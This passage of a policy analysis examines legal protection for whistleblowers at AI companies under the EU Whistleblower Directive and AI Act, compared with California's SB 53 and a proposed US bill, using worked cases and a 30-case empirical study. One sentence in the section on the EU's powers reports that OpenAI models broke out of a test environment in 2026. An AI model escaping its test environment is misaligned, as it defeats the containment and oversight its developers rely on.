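
AI companies increasingly let independent organisations test their models, and safety staff work with these evaluators. An employee with a concern may find it natural to tell the evaluators first, but under the Directive this would usually not count as a report.

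The issue became prominent when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that AIWI's founder wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. The researchers dispute this, saying they do not believe they dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required.

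Their accounts differ. Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating OpenAI's summer incident. Mikita Balesni says that OpenAI no longer trusted someone who was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Jasmine Wang says that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible, and reported it within minutes. Koch and the other two writers say that OpenAI repeated its accusation without giving further evidence. All three writers support whistleblowers or have criticised AI companies' self-regulation, and their article does not settle which account is right.

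US law appears to govern the dismissals, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the researchers worked in the EU or under EU contracts. The Directive therefore has no bearing on whether OpenAI acted lawfully. But a similar case could easily arise in the EU, for example in Paris or Dublin.

If a researcher at the company gave an evaluator confidential information about a breach, the Directive would probably not protect them. An evaluator is not a public authority, and a confidential conversation with one is not public disclosure. The conversation could count as internal reporting if the company had appointed the evaluator to run its reporting channel, which the Directive allows, but evaluators do not normally have that role. Telling the AI Office the same thing later would not help either, because the employer could say that it dismissed the researcher for the earlier conversation.

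Oddly, this means the Directive can protect an engineer who gives a story to a newspaper, if the danger is urgent enough, but not one who speaks privately to an expert bound by a confidentiality agreement. The distinction has some justification, because authorities have legal duties to protect a source's identity and follow up on a report, while an evaluator may have neither the duty nor the power to act. Companies also have a legitimate interest in controlling who learns about weaknesses in their security.

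The Directive can protect the evaluator's own staff if they report a breach to the AI Office, because they learn about the company through their work. An engineer's concern might reach the authorities this way, but the engineer who first raised it would still be exposed.

### Four worked cases

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical insiders. It assumes that national law implements the Directive correctly and adds nothing to it, and that none of the insiders goes to the press.

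| Case | Protected from retaliation? | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Munich tells the AI Office that a released model with systemic risk has weak security against theft. | Probably protected | Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, so the engineer has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Koivula and Koch use a similar example. |
| An engineer in Munich tells the AI Office that colleagues are using a dangerous model that the company does not plan to release. | Unclear | The company may rely on the research exemptions or on Recital 97. The engineer can argue that the company put the model into service for its own use in the EU. |
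| An engineer in Munich reports that the company has dropped a safety test. No law required the test, but the company had promised it in a voluntary policy. | Probably not protected | Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself a breach. The engineer would need a rule whose purpose the company had defeated. |
| An engineer in California, with an American contract, tells the AI Office that a released model has weak security. | Probably not protected | The AI Office can act on the report, but EU law does not govern the engineer's employment. |

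Protection is most likely to change soon for engineers who report dangers in an unreleased model. If the Commission finds that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act during internal research, and the courts agree, these engineers would probably be protected. An engineer whose company intends to release the model later can rely on the Commission's view that the Act's duties begin with training.

Whether an engineer who reports a dropped safety test is protected depends on what kind of promise the company made. If the company had signed the Code of Practice and included the test in the safety framework it gave the AI Office, dropping the test would be evidence of a breach of Article 55. A promise made in advertising might also bring the report under the Directive, which covers breaches of EU consumer law, including the ban on misleading customers in ways that affect their decisions. But few people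 choose a chatbot because of one safety test, so the engineer would struggle to show that the promise mattered to customers. The engineer would be better protected in France, where the law also covers reports of threats to the general interest.

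## Proposals for wider protection and the objections to them

Most of the changes campaigners want in the EU would make the existing protection work better but not extend it to reports of dangers that break no law. The main proposals for protecting those reports come from the United States and were written with American law in mind.

### Proposals for the EU

In AIWI's *We fight for your protection*, AIWI and its partner on European policy, the German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk, ask for a well-resourced reporting channel at the AI Office, a proper roll-out of the Directive, and company commitments against retaliation that insiders can rely on. The list does not include a wider definition of a breach. The AI Office has since opened its Whistleblower Tool, but the Code of Practice did not give staff the non-retaliation commitments.

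The definition could change because the Commission is reviewing the Directive. A public consultation closed on 22 April 2026. Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how well national laws were working, and to consider extending the Directive to further areas of EU law. Four months after that deadline, Whistleblowing Monitor described the evaluation as still under way.

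NEIWA (2026), the network of national authorities that handle whistleblower reports, proposed to the Commission that the Directive cover "serious wrongdoing", including breaches of national law, as a minimum standard. It also asked the EU to make every member state accept anonymous reports and to set minimum standards for penalties. These changes would help many whistleblowers, but probably not the engineer in Munich whose company dropped a voluntary safety test, because the company broke no national law either. The European Pirates, a political party, named AI-related risks as a weakness in the Directive's scope.

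Some of the Directive's strongest supporters oppose revising it. In *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, an article for the Whistleblowing International Network, Nowers and Terracol (2026) accept that the text has gaps but think poor national implementation does more harm. They expect business groups to use any revision to weaken the law, for example by raising the threshold for mandatory internal reporting channels from 50 workers to 250, which would exempt many AI start-ups. Nowers and Terracol would prefer the Commission to issue guidance and take member states to court.

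Adding a danger standard to the Directive means taking the risk of reopening it. Legislators could leave the Directive alone and instead amend Article 87 of the AI Act to protect reports of systemic risk, whether or not a company has infringed the Act. But reopening the AI Act is not much safer. When Parliament and Council last did so, in 2026, they postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

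### The danger standard

Under a danger standard, insiders would not have to identify a rule, but legislators would still have to decide how serious and how likely the danger must be and who may receive the report.

The best-known wording comes from the US federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that this wording has been in use for decades and that courts have not limited it to catastrophes.

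In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a US federal appeals court limited whistleblower protection further, saying that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The court excluded harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions. An engineer who fears a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe might therefore get no protection, even though many safety researchers would take such a risk seriously.

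California's SB 53 sets a higher bar. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, it protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, as well as reports of violations of SB 53's own disclosure requirements. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several listed ways. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best-practice guide, would drop that list and protect reports of danger however it arises. (Abra Ganz is a researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank that works with AIWI.)

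SB 53 also protects few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a safety researcher and an engineer both report the same danger, and it breaks no law, SB 53 may protect only the researcher.

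The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. But the bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete that condition. They argue that an insider would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. Their criticism is persuasive, although the condition gives companies a reason to act on concerns early.

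The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

The table compares the three schemes.

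| | Article 87 with the Directive | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers protection** | A breach of the AI Act, including one that is very likely to occur or that defeats a rule's purpose | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
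| **Who is covered** | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| **Who may receive a report** | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public under strict conditions | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or colleagues able to deal with the problem |

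Of the three, the EU protects the widest range of people and is the only one to protect some public disclosures, but it is also the only one that always requires a breach.

The law could also protect people who report that a company has broken its own promises, which would help the engineer in Munich. When an expert group in California seemed to suggest protecting only reports of conduct that violates company policy, LawAI, a legal research institute, advised strongly against it. Under such a limit, a company could reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The objection is weaker if a broken promise is only one of several grounds for protection, but careful companies would still take on more legal risk than careless ones.

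### What the American guide would add in Europe

The Directive already includes much of what Ganz and Koch recommend, such as protection for contractors, applicants and relatives. They cite its deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback as a model. Apart from the danger standard, four of their recommendations are particularly relevant to AI companies.

One proposal is for the law to cover people at outside organisations that test AI models. Gitau and colleagues explain that these evaluators often work under an unpaid partnership with the AI company, so American law may not treat them as its employees or contractors. The EU Whistleblower Directive already covers evaluators' staff, and its Article 4 extends the protective measures to organisations connected with the person who reports. If an evaluator's employee reported a breach and the AI company then cut off the evaluator's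 access to its models, the evaluator could argue that this was retaliation.

Ganz and Koch also want to protect people who raise concerns as part of their job. A safety researcher may write weekly memos about dangerous test results, and an employer could argue that these are ordinary work, not whistleblower reports. The Directive defines internal reporting broadly, as any communication of information on breaches within an organisation, but Article 7 refers to the company's official reporting channels. A researcher who has only told a manager would be safer repeating the concern through the official channel.

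Compensation for lost equity (shares and similar rights) matters because equity makes up so much of the pay at AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers in the US, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The Directive requires full compensation for damage, which should include lost equity, but national courts would have to decide how to value shares that an employee had not yet earned.

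The fourth recommendation is that any agency receiving reports should have technical AI expertise or be able to call on it. This applies to the AI Office and to national authorities, many of which are new to the subject.

The American proposals conflict on public disclosure. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting it in the US, because such protection would be unprecedented there. In a proposal from the same month, Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, recommend protecting it when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. These conditions are close to those in Article 15 of the Directive.

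### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Better protection will achieve little if people stay silent for reasons other than fear of retaliation. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what encouraged and discouraged past whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, and used interviews and press reports to record 58 details of each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

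At least 87 per cent of these whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unfairly. Beri and Baker give ranges where information was missing. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 per cent, and doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged at least 40 per cent. The second figure suggests that a capable authority may matter about as much to insiders as legal protection. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside it.

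Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of those four were later identified. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting. They think that their sample understates the demand for anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, and that stress led some people to choose badly.

Beri and Baker acknowledge other limits of the study. It covers only thirty cases, 73 per cent of them from the US, and all involve reports that succeeded. It leaves out people who stayed silent, whom a new law would need to persuade. The study also concerns wrongdoing, so it offers little direct evidence about insiders who report lawful dangers.

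Beri and Baker also recommend financial rewards. Money was a motive in only 27 per cent of the cases, but rewards were rarely offered. Experiments by other researchers suggest that rewards increase reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI insiders, who may be giving up very well-paid careers, unless the penalties are large enough to make this unnecessary.

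Under the AI Act, fines on providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, and a 10 per cent reward would be €30 million. But the AI Office does not offer rewards, and a share of the fine would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine. In France, an insider who is paid directly for a report could lose their legal status as a whistleblower. Compensation for losses fits European law more easily, and NEIWA notes that some member states already fund financial support from penalties.

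### Vagueness, leaks and unfounded reports

Employers can object that "danger" is too vague. Supporters reply that American courts have long experience with the term, but that experience comes largely from disputes over government jobs and gives companies little guidance on AI. Legislators could answer the objection better by protecting reports of "systemic risk" as the AI Act defines it. Providers of the most capable models must already apply that definition to comply with Article 55, so they could hardly claim that it is too vague for them to know which reports are protected. However, the definition would exclude an employee who worries about a small company's protein-design model.

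A wider right to report could also lead to leaks of trade secrets or of information that helps attackers. Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting reports of dangers that break no law only when insiders make them to an authority, while keeping the stricter conditions for going public. Gitau and colleagues would also exclude classified information from any protection for public disclosure. Someone could still steal the information from the authority, so an authority that holds details of how to defeat a model's safeguards needs security close to that of the company that built the model.

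Limiting reports to authorities also has a drawback. If an insider reported a danger that broke no law and the authority did nothing, the Directive would offer no other channel, and the insider would have to rely on human rights law.

Unfounded reports are a more practical problem. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. In 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips, referrals and complaints, and 47 whistleblowers won awards. A danger standard can also filter out unfounded reports. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would share the insider's belief, so a safety researcher would have to meet a stricter test than a receptionist. The Directive already penalises people who knowingly report false information.

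Even so, an honest but mistaken report can create weeks of work for a company, and the employer would still have to justify any later dismissal. Companies already face this burden when an employee reasonably but wrongly reports a breach, and a danger standard would make it more common.

### The EU's powers and the AI Office's capacity

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the Directive's purpose is to improve the enforcement of EU law. One objection is therefore that reports of conduct that breaks no EU law are a matter for member states. This objection is serious for a general danger standard covering every industry, but weaker for AI, because the AI Act already regulates the companies concerned, largely under the EU's power over the internal market.

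Parts of the Act also allow authorities to respond to danger without first finding an infringement. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 allows the Office to request measures to reduce the risk. Article 82 gives national authorities a similar power over high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Protecting people who report such dangers would help authorities use these powers. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

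The AI Office may not have enough people to handle many more reports. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to The Next Web. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 staff across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain, where Ganz heads AI policy, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

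Reports of dangers that break no law would probably take the most work, because staff could not simply compare the company's conduct with a rule. But a good report can also save work, because the Office can learn from it which documents to request. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can help with difficult cases, provided the Office protects the insider's identity when it consults them.

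### What could change without a new EU law

Only EU legislation could create a danger standard that applies in all 27 member states. Much of the rest could happen sooner.

Member states can adopt rules more favourable to whistleblowers under Article 25 of the Directive, without waiting for new EU legislation. Germany could add dangers from AI to its list of protected subjects, or follow France and Ireland in protecting some reports that involve no breach. Governments could also accept anonymous reports, pay for legal advice, and let courts suspend a dismissal while a case is pending. NEIWA identified the lack of effective interim measures as a major gap.

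The AI Office cannot change who is protected, but it can clarify the existing law. Formal guidance on when the Act applies to internal deployment would be especially useful, although a narrow reading would hurt insiders. The Office could also publish anonymous figures on the reports it receives and what it does about them, which would help with the doubts about follow-up that Beri and Baker found.

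Companies could act fastest. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy*. Publication lets outsiders check a policy, but staff also need a promise they can enforce. A company could promise in its employment contracts not to retaliate against anyone who reports a serious danger to a competent authority, and name the AI Office as one such authority. It could also say which safety concerns staff may discuss with outside evaluators, a question central to the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. An engineer in California could rely on such a contract in an American court, where the Directive would be of little use.
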